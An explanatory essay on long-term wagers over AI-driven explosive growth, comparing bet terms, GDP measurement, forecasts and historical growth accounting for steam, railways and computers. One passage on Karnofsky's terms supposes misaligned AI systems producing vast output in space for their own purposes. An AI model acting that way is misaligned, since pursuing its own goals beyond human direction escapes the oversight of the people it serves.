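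Only the Sanders bet gives Barnett a second way to win, through energy. Joules don't depend on prices, so a huge expansion of factories and data centres would show up in energy use even if it didn't show up in GDP. The world uses about 600 exajoules of primary energy a year, and a 30 per cent increase would mean roughly 5,700 gigawatts of extra continuous supply. A bet still needs to specify how to count energy, because statisticians can count solar electricity at its own energy content or as the fuel a power station would have burned to produce it, which is about two and a half times as much.

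### Four times the output in twenty years

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad, so his bet with Caplan covers both outcomes. Caplan reports in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

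If output grows 7.2 per cent a year for twenty years, it rises 4.02-fold. Karnofsky then wins, but Barnett loses both his bets on output because no single year comes near 30 per cent. At about 5 per cent a year, roughly the world's pace in the two decades after 1950, output would rise less than threefold. Gallup's *The Coming $100 Trillion* estimates average growth of 2.5 per cent up to 2050, which would make output in 2044 about 1.6 times its 2024 level.

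The downside condition gets harder to meet as the world gets richer. In 2025, output would have had to fall by about half. If output grows at 2.5 per cent until 2043, a catastrophe in 2044 would have to cut it by nearly 70 per cent. Karnofsky would lose even if a depression cut output by 40 per cent that year, which would be the worst fall on record.

The next table shows who wins on several paths, assuming that American output per person moves with world output.

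| Path of output | Barnett's output condition | Karnofsky | Fast-growth side of the Moll bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% every year from 2024 to 2044 | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| 31% in 2032, 3% in all other years | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| 31% in 2038, 3% in all other years | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| 3% until 2035, then 20% every year | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Falls to 45% of the 2024 level in 2040, then recovers slowly | Loses | Wins | Loses |

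In the fourth path, output in 2044 is about seven times its 2024 level. Few people would say Barnett's view of AI had failed, but he would have to pay Caplan because his condition tests for a sudden jump. Karnofsky's condition tests for how much the economy changes in total.

### The Moll terms

The economist Benjamin Moll posted his proposed bet on X on 14 August 2026, and the parties agreed on final terms the next day. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records these terms, which are much more detailed than those of the other three bets.

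The parties will use real GDP per person from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts. The BEA publishes the series quarterly, adjusted for inflation and the seasons. Growth must total at least 15 per cent over four quarters, an average of about 3.6 per cent a quarter. One quarter at that pace isn't enough, although journalists would report it as annual growth of 15 per cent.

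Under the peak rule, the fast-growth side wins in quarter *Q* if

output per person in *Q* ≥ 1.15 × the highest output per person in any quarter up to *Q* − 4.

Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 90 in a recession and recovers to 104 within a year. It has grown by 15.6 per cent from its low point, but this growth doesn't count because output is only 4 per cent above the old peak and would have to reach 115. Without this rule, a severe enough recession would make the fast-growth side more likely to win. In the rebound from the first Covid-19 lockdowns, output in the second quarter of 2021 was about 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, fairly close to the 15 per cent threshold.

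The population clause, which William MacAskill posted on X, counts only human beings. If American output rose by 20 per cent in a year when the government added 60 million AI systems to its population count of 340 million, official output per person would rise by only 2 per cent. Under the clause, it would rise by 20 per cent. The clause would not clearly settle whether to count ems, which are copies of human minds. If a court ruled that a copy of a particular woman's mind was a human being, the slow-growth side could argue for counting that copy, and perhaps a million other copies of her too.

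The BEA estimates each quarter's GDP three times in the months after the quarter ends, then revises the figures for years. If a release puts growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties rely on the third estimate for that quarter. Otherwise, they act on the release at once. For example, if an early figure is 15.2 per cent but the third estimate is 14.8, the quarter doesn't count.

This rule slightly favours the fast-growth side. If the BEA first reports growth of 15.7 per cent and later lowers it to 14, the bet stays settled for fast growth, because revisions don't reopen it. But if the BEA reports 14.2 per cent for a quarter in 2031 and raises it to 15.6 the next year, the revision settles the bet for fast growth. Upward revisions can do this until the BEA first publishes a figure for the last quarter of 2033. The advantage is small, because both cases require growth near 15 per cent,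 but the bet could easily have avoided it by applying the third estimate to every quarter.

### What real GDP can miss

All these conditions depend on what "real output" means, which is harder to say than most bettors assume. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, starts from how economists calculate it. Philip Trammell is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies the future of AI, and one of the authors of the 2026 survey of economists. If people buy *n* goods, real growth is

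*g* = *σ*₁*g*₁ + *σ*₂*g*₂ + … + *σₙgₙ*,

where *gᵢ* is the growth in the quantity of good *i* and *σᵢ* is its share of all spending. A good that takes 20 per cent of spending adds 0.2 points to growth when its quantity rises by 1 per cent.

When a good becomes so abundant that people barely want more of it, its price and share of spending fall so far that even a huge increase in its output adds very little to GDP. Trammell's example is old books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

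New goods can even lower the growth rate while making everyone better off. In another of his examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of concerts grows by 1 per cent a year. Once people spend half their money on each, growth is 3 per cent. As food becomes more plentiful, an extra meal is worth less and less compared with an extra concert. The share of spending on concerts therefore rises towards 100 per cent and growth falls towards 1 per cent, although people have as much food as they would have had without concerts, and music as well.

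Trammell also gives a model in which growth never accelerates although the output of every good eventually becomes infinite. Goods become free one after another, and people spend only on those that will become free within the next unit of time. A good that will become free after time *i* has a spending share of −4*i* log *i*, and its output grows at a rate of −1/(*i* log *i*). Their product is always 4, so total growth stays at 400 per cent for ever, though the number itself is arbitrary. Spending keeps moving to goods that are still scarce, which exactly cancels the acceleration in each good's output.

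He separates this problem from ordinary flaws in the statistics, such as GDP's omission of free software and home cooking. Researchers could in principle value those by asking people how much money they would accept to go without them, but no survey can fix the deeper problem. The formula for real GDP gives a consistent measure of prosperity if everyone has the same tastes and rich and poor spend the same fraction of their budgets on each good. But people spend a smaller fraction on food as they get richer, so real GDP depends on the order in which things happen. A good adds more if it grows quickly while it has a large share of spending than if it grows just as quickly later, when its share is smaller.

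In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines a second America that is identical to the real one in 1950 and again in 2025, but got the iPhone in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Even with perfect statistics, measured growth from 1950 to 2025 could differ between the two countries. He concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer thinks this goes too far and compares GDP to work in physics, which also depends on the path taken.

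People who bet on AI want to use GDP to distinguish between possible futures, but Trammell thinks it does that poorly. He accepts that countries with higher GDP are nearly always more prosperous, and that GDP tracks both recessions and long-run progress within a country.

### Official or conceptual output

Official statistics also have practical problems. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that AI improves much faster than spending on it rises. Statisticians already deal with this for computers by adjusting prices for quality. If a new computer costs the same as last year's and does four times as much, they record a 75 per cent fall in price and a fourfold rise in quantity. The American consumer price index for computers fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, largely because of these adjustments.

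The same adjustment for AI could decide whether the fast-growth side wins the Moll bet, even though officials would choose it for other reasons. Suppose AI services that count as final output account for 10 per cent of spending in two successive years, their quality quadruples from the first year to the second, and nothing else changes. With no quality adjustment, real growth is zero. With a full adjustment, it is about 18.5 per cent on the BEA's formula, which averages growth measured at the first year's prices and at the second year's.

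Statisticians can also miss income altogether. According to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page, Trammell and three colleagues estimate that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income Nvidia generates in America. This income is hard to account for because Nvidia designs chips but pays other firms to make them. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. Growth of 15.5 per cent would then be reported as 13.5 per cent, too low even for the close-call rule.

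Karnofsky tried to avoid such problems by asking that output be counted "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan agreed to try to count "weird" production that official figures might exclude, such as things autonomous AIs build in outer space that no human makes, sells or buys. Karnofsky was thinking of misaligned AI systems that produce huge amounts for their own purposes and neither enrich nor attack people. Perhaps no country would count that as its output, but it would be hard to deny that something dramatic had happened.

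GDP values goods at what buyers pay, but nobody buys what machines in orbit make for themselves, so someone has to assign that output a price. Valued at cost, it might be worth a thousand times the present world economy, or almost nothing if the machines made everything cheaply from asteroids and sunlight.

More ordinary production raises the same difficulty. Suppose people in 2024 spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services. By 2044 robots make twenty times as many manufactured goods, services haven't changed, and people spend a tenth of their money on manufactured goods. Economists could defend several different estimates of how much output has grown.

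| Method | Output in 2044 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Value everything at 2024 prices | 10.5 |
| Value everything at 2044 prices | 1.1 |
| Update the prices continuously; the share of manufactures falls steadily as they grow | 2.5 |
| Update the prices continuously; the share falls only after the growth has ended | 4.5 |

Karnofsky wins under two of these methods and loses under the other two. Asking for conceptual output doesn't settle the bet, because all four figures describe the same goods and none is a measurement error. Trammell rejects the first method. He argues that if somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, output valued at old prices would explode, but the world would just have free orange juice. The last two methods resemble what the BEA does and differ only in the path between the same two endpoints.

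Karnofsky is also partly protected because he wins if Caplan judges it "plausible" that output met the condition, even if the best estimate isn't above four. If Caplan thought both 2.5 and 4.5 were reasonable answers, he should rule for Karnofsky. But Caplan is both judge and opponent, and the ruling would depend on how generously he read "plausible".

Official data are the better choice for the Moll bet because anyone can look up the result, and because the bet runs for little more than seven years, which gives new goods less time to distort the figures. The main weakness of using official data is that measured growth could stay below 15 per cent even if the economy changed enormously, but bettors can allow for this in advance. Someone betting on an AI boom who gives it a 30 per cent chance, and expects measured growth to stay below 15 per cent in a third of such booms, would put their chance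 of winning at 20 per cent.

A judge's future opinion about machines in orbit is much harder to allow for. Conceptual output still makes sense for a twenty-year bet if the bettors trust the judge, because official statistics may no longer cover much of what is produced by then. The bettors could reduce the scope for argument by choosing one of the four methods in the table and agreeing whether goods that no human wants count. They could also follow Barnett and Sanders and add a physical measure. Trammell himself suggests energy use for measuring how fast civilisation is using up the resources of the universe, and different measures for how well off people are.

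### Growth forecasts

The economists, AI experts and other forecasters in the 2026 survey expect growth far below any of these thresholds. Karger and colleagues asked them about average annual US GDP growth over two five-year periods.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
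| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent is only slightly above the recent average of 2.4, but it is more optimistic than most. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the researchers compared with it were between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent for the same years. The economists mostly attributed their caution to how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

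Even assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s is below the 4.1 per cent that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. Their typical 80 per cent range is wide, from 1 to 7 per cent, and the range for AI experts reaches 9.3 per cent.

These averages are weaker evidence about the Moll bet than they seem. A single year that met the bet's condition, with ordinary growth in the other four, would give a five-year average of about 5 per cent, which is within the economists' range for 2025–29 if AI progresses rapidly. The survey also doesn't cover 2030 to 2033, when the fast-growth side has its best chance. Still, economists gave rapid progress by 2030 only a 14 per cent chance. The fast-growth side needs a 20 per cent chance of winning to break even, so that scenario alone would not be enough, even if explosive growth always followed.

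In a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 forecasters gave Caplan an 85 per cent chance of winning his bet with Barnett. The figure was the same in December 2024, when half of the forecasts lay between 75 and 92 per cent. The forecast implies a 15 per cent chance that Barnett wins, a little less than the 20 per cent he needs to break even. A play-money market on the same condition, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, put the probability of the condition being met at 45 per cent in July 2025. Both forecasts predate the AI models released in 2026.

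Trammell gives explosive growth better odds, though over a longer period. He imagines robots that can make everything, including more robots. If each can build *A* robots a year and society invests a fraction *s* of its output in building them, the number of robots and total output both grow at a rate of *sA*. If society invested a fifth of its output, each robot would need to be able to build 1.5 robots a year for growth to reach 30 per cent, or two if a tenth of all robots wore out annually. This doesn't seem demanding, since some octopuses multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He argues that licensing rules couldn't stop such machines for good, because some country would eventually let them work.

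But he also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently limits GDP growth before it has risen more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth stays below that level even with everything automated, perhaps because of new goods. The chance that growth never rises more than tenfold is therefore 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3), or one half. Ten times the present world rate is about 30 per cent, close to Barnett's threshold, so Trammell gives roughly even odds that the world will ever cross it. The bets require growth to cross it by 2043, and he thinks regulation and slow adoption could hold growth back for two or three decades.

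### Growth from any source

None of the four conditions mentions AI. Karnofsky wanted to capture the idea that things would get "extremely crazy (due to AI)", but a nuclear war that halved world output would also win him the bet, and cheap fusion power could win the Moll bet for the fast-growth side. People who only want to know whether growth will explode may not mind this, since AI is the most likely cause of growth on that scale.

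The omission would make it impossible to settle a bet on which technology comes first. If Hanson is right and ems make the economy double every three months, world output will grow sixteenfold in a year. Barnett would then collect from both Caplan and Sanders, and he would owe Hanson if the ems had also emptied the labour force.

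## Crediting growth to one technology

Suppose labour force participation in the United States has dropped below 10 per cent and the Barnett bet is due. A judge has to decide whether emulation-like or AGI-like automation contributes more to GDP. Economic historians have tried to measure what steam engines, railways and computers each added to an economy, and the judge could use their methods. But estimates for the same technology have differed by as much as tenfold, and some took more than a century to appear.

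### Four meanings of "first"

People usually say these bets are about which technology comes first. Barnett titled his Metaculus question a bet on "whether ems will come before de novo AGI". Coming first could mean being the first to exist, the first to be widely used, the first to raise growth, or the larger of the two when the bet's trigger condition is met.

For steam power in Britain, these meanings give dates up to a century apart. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, when mines were already using cruder engines. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that steam matched water as a source of power only in 1830 and added most to growth between 1850 and 1870.

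The next table applies the four meanings to an imagined future. Ordinary AI can do almost any job by 2040, is in most workplaces by 2045 and has visibly raised growth by 2050. The first working em appears in 2060. When participation falls below 10 per cent in 2075, ems account for 60 per cent of everything machines produce.

| Meaning of "first" | Steam in Britain | Winner in the imagined future |
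|---|---|---|
| First to exist | Watt's patent in 1769 | Barnett |
| First to be widely used | Level with water power in 1830 | Barnett |
| First to raise growth | Little effect before 1830, most in 1850–70 | Barnett |
| Larger at the trigger | Nine times as much power as water by 1870 | Hanson |

The Barnett bet, as reported, uses the last meaning, and so does the Fox bet. Hanson could therefore collect decades after ordinary AI had transformed the economy, which most people wouldn't expect from the title of the Metaculus question. The online FAQ *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* describes his view differently. It says that as of 2024 he believed ems would arrive before other forms of "cheap" AGI, which is closest to the meaning of being widely used first.

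A technology can arrive late, face tough competition and still become economically important, as steam did. Water power had been in use for many centuries before steam and stayed cheaper for many uses long after Watt. Steam took about sixty years to catch up, then far surpassed water over the next forty. A reader at Overcoming Bias thought that precisely simulated brains would have little economic significance because they would arrive late and face tough competition, which may be right despite the example of steam.

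### Growth accounting

Economists usually measure the sources of growth with a method that Robert Solow introduced in 1957, called growth accounting. It divides output growth into three parts:

output growth = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + residual.

The residual is the growth left over after subtracting what extra machines and workers contributed. Economists call it total factor productivity, and it includes the effects of better technology, better organisation and any errors in the data. Britain's economy grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873. Extra capital accounted for 0.90 percentage points of that, extra labour for 0.75 and the residual for 0.75.

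A single technology can raise growth because firms own more of it or because the industry that supplies it becomes more productive. Its contribution is therefore

A technology's contribution to economic growth is the income share of its capital multiplied by the growth of that capital, plus the output share of the industry that supplies the technology multiplied by productivity growth in that industry.

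Between 1850 and 1870, for example, railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to growth in British output per worker. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 per cent a year and earned 2.1 per cent of national income, and multiplying these gives 0.12 points. Productivity on the railways rose by 3.5 per cent a year, and they produced 4 per cent of output, which gives the other 0.14 points.

Applying this to the Barnett bet requires first deciding whether "contributing more to GDP" refers to output or to growth. Suppose ordinary AI accounts for 40 per cent of national income and its stock is growing by 10 per cent a year, while ems account for 15 per cent and their stock is growing by 40 per cent. Leaving out productivity gains, ordinary AI adds 4 percentage points to growth and ems add 6. Barnett wins if the judge compares shares of output, but Hanson wins on contributions to growth. The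 reported wording fits output better, but it is only a summary. A new technology that is spreading fast will generally do better on growth, so the ambiguity helps the side whose technology came later.

To apply the formula, a judge must also be able to work out what each kind of machine earns. Firms that own their computers don't pay themselves rent, so economists have to estimate what the computers earn. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) assumed that every kind of capital earns the same return after allowing for its loss of value. For personal computers in 1997, they added a return of about 4 per cent, depreciation of about 30 per cent and a fall in price of 34 per cent. On those figures, a firm would only have bought a $1,000 computer if it earned about $680 a year.

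This method would credit more output to machines that lose value faster. Suppose firms own $1 trillion of AI models that become obsolete as quickly as those computers did, and $1 trillion of ems that lose a tenth of their value each year. If both return 4 per cent a year after the loss in value, the method would credit the models with $680 billion and the ems with $140 billion, so Barnett would win. If the bettors had chosen output net of that loss, each technology would contribute $40 billion and the bet would be a tie.

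### Steam and railways

Crafts applied the single-technology formula to steam for the period 1760 to 1910. He added the contributions of stationary engines and railways together, because early railways depended entirely on steam.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steam in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
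| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The figures are in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker. They are small because steam engines were expensive to run for a long time and never made up much of the capital stock. One horsepower in a textile mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870 as engineers learned to use high-pressure steam. The 2003 paper puts the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years. The abstract of the published article, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak effect about a hundred years after the invention.

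Railways accounted for more than two thirds of steam's contribution in its best period, so counting them as a separate technology would reduce that contribution from 0.38 points to 0.12. Hanson and Barnett could similarly disagree about how to credit a robot factory that ems manage, or a drug that an em discovered with the help of a language model.

Crafts warns that growth accounting doesn't tell us how much slower growth would have been without the technology. If nobody had invented the railway, investors would have put some of the money into canals or factories. Robert Fogel tried to allow for such alternatives in his work on American railways in the 1960s, using a measure he called social savings. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, defines it as the extra amount society would have to pay to do what it does now without the innovation:

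social saving = (cost per unit without the innovation − cost per unit with it) × quantity used with it.

If a million people each buy something for $8 that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. For railways, Fogel compared the cost of moving freight in 1890 with the cost of moving the same goods between the same places by other means. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. But canals were cheap, and he estimated that railways saved at most 4.7 per cent of national income on freight. For part of the calculation, he worked out the routes of 37 extra canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that Americans might have dug without railways.

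Leunig reports that Albert Fishlow's estimate was about double Fogel's. He also explains that the method overstates the benefit, because people would have shipped less if shipping had cost more. Allowing for this cuts Fogel's figure for agricultural freight by 28 per cent and Fishlow's freight figure by 48 per cent. Paul David argued that the true benefit might instead be ten times as large, because cheap transport let other industries grow and lower their own costs. He gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the Sears mail-order business, which needed to ship huge numbers of goods quickly.

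*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) found evidence that railways had a large indirect effect. It used census data on manufacturing in each county to estimate how access to distant markets changed production. Many firms were using too few workers and materials, perhaps because they couldn't borrow, so an extra dollar of inputs brought in more than a dollar of sales. Railways encouraged these firms to expand. The paper estimates that without railways, but with the same population, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower. That is in addition to the direct saving on transport, which it puts at 2.7 per cent based on Fogel's work. If fewer immigrants had come because the country was poorer, it estimates that the loss would have been 27 per cent.

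They also estimate that railway owners received only 7 per cent of what society gained from their investment. An income-based rule would miss the rest, which matters if owners keep a larger share of the benefits from one technology than from the other. Suppose ems and ordinary AI are equally useful, but em owners keep half of the benefit while competition leaves AI companies with a tenth. Under an income-based rule, ems would appear to contribute five times as much.

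Fogel pointed out that railways could have taken over all freight while being only slightly cheaper than canals, in which case they would have been worth very little to society. This is awkward for the bet, because if ems and ordinary AI can each do nearly everything the other can, removing either one would barely reduce output, even if together they have replaced nine tenths of human workers.

### Computers and the AI boom

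Oliner and Sichel measured the contribution of computers while the boom was still under way. In 1994 they had found it modest, because computers were a small part of all capital. Between 1991 and 1995 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year, but it earned only 1.4 per cent of income, so it added about a quarter of a point to growth. In February 2000 they found that hardware had added about 0.6 points a year since 1996. They attributed about two thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth during the 1990s to information technology. The growing use of computers, software and communication equipment contributed nearly half a point to that speed-up, and more efficient production of computers and their chips contributed a quarter of a point.

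They could publish so soon because government agencies already kept detailed figures on the stocks and prices of computers. Even so, other economists who studied the same boom disagreed about hardware:

- Karl Whelan estimated more than 0.8 points a year. He assumed that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them, which made his stock of computers about a third larger.
- Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated 0.36 points. They used a broader definition of output and assumed that new computers take a year to become useful.
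- Michael Kiley estimated a negative contribution, because he thought that installing so many new computers disrupted firms by more than the existing ones helped.

Robert Gordon agreed that making computers had become much more efficient but concluded that using them had contributed nothing to the speed-up. However, *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* describes an emerging consensus that both the production and the use of information technology had contributed substantially.

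| Technology | Period measured | Studies | Delay | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Peak in 1850–70 | Crafts, 2003 | Over 130 years | 0.12 points a year without railways, 0.38 with them |
| Railways in the US | 1890 | Fogel, 1964; Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024 | 74 and 134 years | 2.7% to 27% of output or productivity |
| Computer hardware in the US | Late 1990s | Oliner and Sichel, 2000, and others | Months | Below zero to over 0.8 points a year |

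Economists have been just as divided about AI's contribution to American growth in 2025, according to estimates listed in Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information processing equipment and software. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis attributed 39 per cent of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment, while Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for the year at basically zero.

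Estimates differ partly in how they treat imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a data centre full of imported chips adds less to GDP than it costs. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find that AI investment gave demand an outsized boost in 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added about 0.73 points to growth of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. Knightley, writing for the bank ING, attributes 50.2 per cent of growth in the year to the second quarter to technology investment on his broadest measure, which doesn't subtract imports. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* puts the direct effect at roughly nil outside that quarter.

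All these figures measure spending on AI, not what AI produces once it is running. Rubinton and Patro (2026) point out in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that AI already affects GDP through investment, while economists still debate its effect on productivity. Whether spending counts could decide the Barnett bet. In the year of the trigger, ordinary AI could do most of the work while companies spent heavily on scanners and hardware for ems. Emulation might then account for most of that year's growth without having done much work. The bettors should specify that only work done by the AI or the ems counts.

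A judge only needs to know which technology contributed more, so errors that affect both figures equally don't matter. To keep the errors equal, the same people must measure both technologies with the same method. Leunig cites one careful study that found steam engines were worth 0.2 per cent of British GDP in 1800, and another that found toll roads were worth at least 1.65 per cent in 1815. He doubts that toll roads were really eight times as valuable. He has more confidence in a study of cinema in three countries, because one author used the same assumptions and the same year for all three.

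If separate studies of two technologies could each be wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, the ratio between the technologies could be wrong by a factor of four. Ems could then appear to produce twice as much as ordinary AI when they produced half as much. Errors of this size could reverse a split of 60 to 40, but not one of 90 to 10.

### When each technology makes the other more useful

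Better data wouldn't always settle the question, because there may be no unique way to divide credit for what two technologies produce together. Suppose output is 100 with neither technology, 120 with ordinary AI alone, 110 with ems alone and 200 with both, perhaps because ems are good at managing people and AI is good at calculation. Together, the technologies add 100, but their separate effects add up to only 30.

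One way to divide the gain is by order of arrival. If AI comes first, it raises output from 100 to 120 and is credited with 20, and ems then raise output from 120 to 200 and are credited with 80. If ems come first, they are credited with 10 and AI with 90. This rule would favor Hanson, who backs ems, only if ems came second, because the second technology is credited with all the extra output that comes from having both.

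The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over both orders. AI gets (20 + 90)/2 = 55 and ems get (80 + 10)/2 = 45. This is the same as giving each technology what it would have added alone, 20 and 10, and splitting the remaining 70 equally.

A fourth rule credits each technology with the amount output would fall if that technology alone disappeared. Output would fall by 90 without AI and by 80 without ems, so the credits add up to 170, which is more than the whole gain.

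| Rule | Ordinary AI | Emulations | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival, AI first | 20 | 80 | Hanson |
| Order of arrival, emulations first | 90 | 10 | Barnett |
| Shapley value | 55 | 45 | Barnett |
| Loss if the technology disappeared | 90 | 80 | Barnett |

The Shapley and disappearance rules always pick the same winner when there are only two technologies. Under both, AI gets 10 more credit than ems, which is the difference between output with AI alone (120) and output with ems alone (110). A judge who only has to name a winner could therefore ignore the joint output and ask which technology would have raised output more by itself. That is still hard to answer, because nobody will have seen an economy with ems and no other AI.

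The credit is divided differently if the technologies can replace each other. Suppose output is 190 with AI alone, 185 with ems alone and 200 with both. If AI arrives first, it gets 90 and ems get 10, so the earlier technology now gets more of the credit. The disappearance rule gives AI 15 and ems 10, which leaves three quarters of the gain uncredited. The Shapley value gives AI 52.5 and ems 47.5.

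Credit also depends on what else the judge counts as a technology. In the original example, neither ems nor other AI can work without computer chips. If chips count as a third contributor, the Shapley values are 38 for chips, 33 for AI and 28 for ems. Oliner and Sichel dealt with a similar problem more simply. They credited computers with 60 per cent of the productivity gains in making chips because American computer makers bought about 60 per cent of the semiconductors used in the country. A judge could likewise divide those gains between ems and other AI according to how many chips each used.

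### Machines that design other machines

The two technologies may also help to create each other. Researchers expect to use machine learning to turn brain scans into working models, so ordinary AI may well design the first ems. If nobody could have built ems without AI, output with ems alone is 100, the same as with neither technology, and the other figures don't change. The Shapley value then gives AI (20 + 100)/2 = 60 and ems (0 + 80)/2 = 40. Crediting by order of arrival gives AI 20 and ems 80.

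Hanson has a good case for the second answer. His prediction is about what kind of machine will do the work, and an em's owner can rent it out for the same wage whoever wrote the software that copied the brain. Barnett could reply that ems would contribute nothing without AI. But if credit passes back to a technology's designer, it should also pass from AI to the human engineers who designed it, and people would end up with credit for all of GDP.

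The reverse case would hurt Hanson. Suppose a company emulates a few thousand brilliant researchers and runs them at high speed, and these ems invent a much better kind of AI that does nearly all the work ten years later. Emulation was decisive, and it may have reached human level before AI did, but Barnett wins because ems earn almost nothing when the trigger fires. Even at the height of their influence, a few thousand ems would have earned a tiny part of national income. The result might have been different if participation had collapsed before their invention spread.

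Research on brain emulation could help ordinary AI even if nobody ever completes an emulation, and it is hard to see how a judge could measure that help. Historians can sometimes trace such contributions. Crafts cites research showing that the main advances in textile machinery began with other sources of power, so they shouldn't be credited to steam. But that research appeared in 1978, long after any bettor could have been paid.

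The most practical rule credits output to the machine that does the work at the time, regardless of who invented it. This will sometimes seem unfair, as it would to Hanson in the case of the emulated researchers, but both sides can understand the rule in advance and set the odds accordingly.

### The computing-power test

The Fox bet avoids most of these problems because it compares the computing power that each side's machines control. The judge doesn't need prices, income shares or a guess about what would have happened without one of the technologies. It also doesn't matter whether an em's earnings are wages, or whether real GDP measures prosperity well. Each chip counts once, so the parts add up to the total even if the two technologies help each other.

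However, how much computing a machine uses may have little to do with how much it produces. An em has to simulate a brain, including parts that may be irrelevant to its job, and a specialised AI may do the same job with a thousandth of the computing. If ems do a fifth of the work and use nine tenths of the computing, Hanson wins against Fox and loses against Barnett. The Fox test thus favours the less efficient technology, which most people would expect to be emulation.

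The meaning of "control" is also unclear. The terms in Hanson's post refer to computing power that an intelligence controls "relatively-directly". Suppose an em manages a company and directs ten thousand AI systems in its data centre. Nearly all the data centre's computing counts for Hanson if the em controls it, but for Fox if each AI system controls the chips it runs on. The answer may also depend on how capable the AI systems are, since narrow programs can't control anything in the bet's sense and must be somebody's tools. The clause that cancels the bet mentions this problem, along with doubts about which devices contain computing power.

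The bet also gives no figure for the computing power of a human brain. Restrepo cites estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, though they are for operations in general. A difference that large could move the date of the decision by about ten years. This could change the winner if ems were gaining quickly on other AI, but not if one technology were far ahead throughout.

The table compares the two tests in four cases. For the GDP test, it credits output to the machine that does the work.

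| Situation when the bet comes due | More GDP | More computing power |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed the ems, which now do most of the work on most of the chips | Emulations | Emulations |
| Ems designed the AI, which now does most of the work on most of the chips | Other AI | Other AI |
| Ems do a fifth of the work on nine tenths of the chips | Other AI | Emulations |
| A few ems direct AI systems that do most of the work | Other AI | Depends on what "control" means |

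Fox and Hanson could remove the doubt in the last case by counting the computing power each kind of mind runs on, rather than what it controls. Data centre operators generally know which programs occupy their machines, because they charge customers for the time. No agency collects those records today, and companies might refuse to hand them over to settle a private bet. A judge might still get a fair estimate from chip sales, electricity use and data from a few large operators, which would be easier than working out what American output would have been without ems.

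## Payment, judges and cancellation over decades

The loser may have to pay forty years after agreeing to the bet. The terms that Hanson, Barnett, Caplan and Moll published don't require anyone to deposit money with a third party in advance, so payment depends on whether the loser is alive, remembers the bet and can afford to pay, and on whether the sum still matters to anyone.

### Dollars, consumer prices or shares

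A fixed sum is the simplest stake, but it suits a long bet poorly because inflation erodes it. In 2008 Bryan Caplan bet the political commentator Mark Steyn $100 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. By the time the bet ended, $100 bought about a sixth less than it had in 2008. One reader of a post by Caplan (2016) had assumed that the stake would be adjusted for inflation, but the terms gave the stake only as "$100".

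Moll and his opponents adjust their stakes for inflation. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the sums are in August 2026 dollars and rise with the American consumer price index. If the fast-growth side wins after prices have risen 25 per cent, Andrew Ho will owe Samuel Albanie $125,000 instead of $100,000. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky has the same kind of adjustment.

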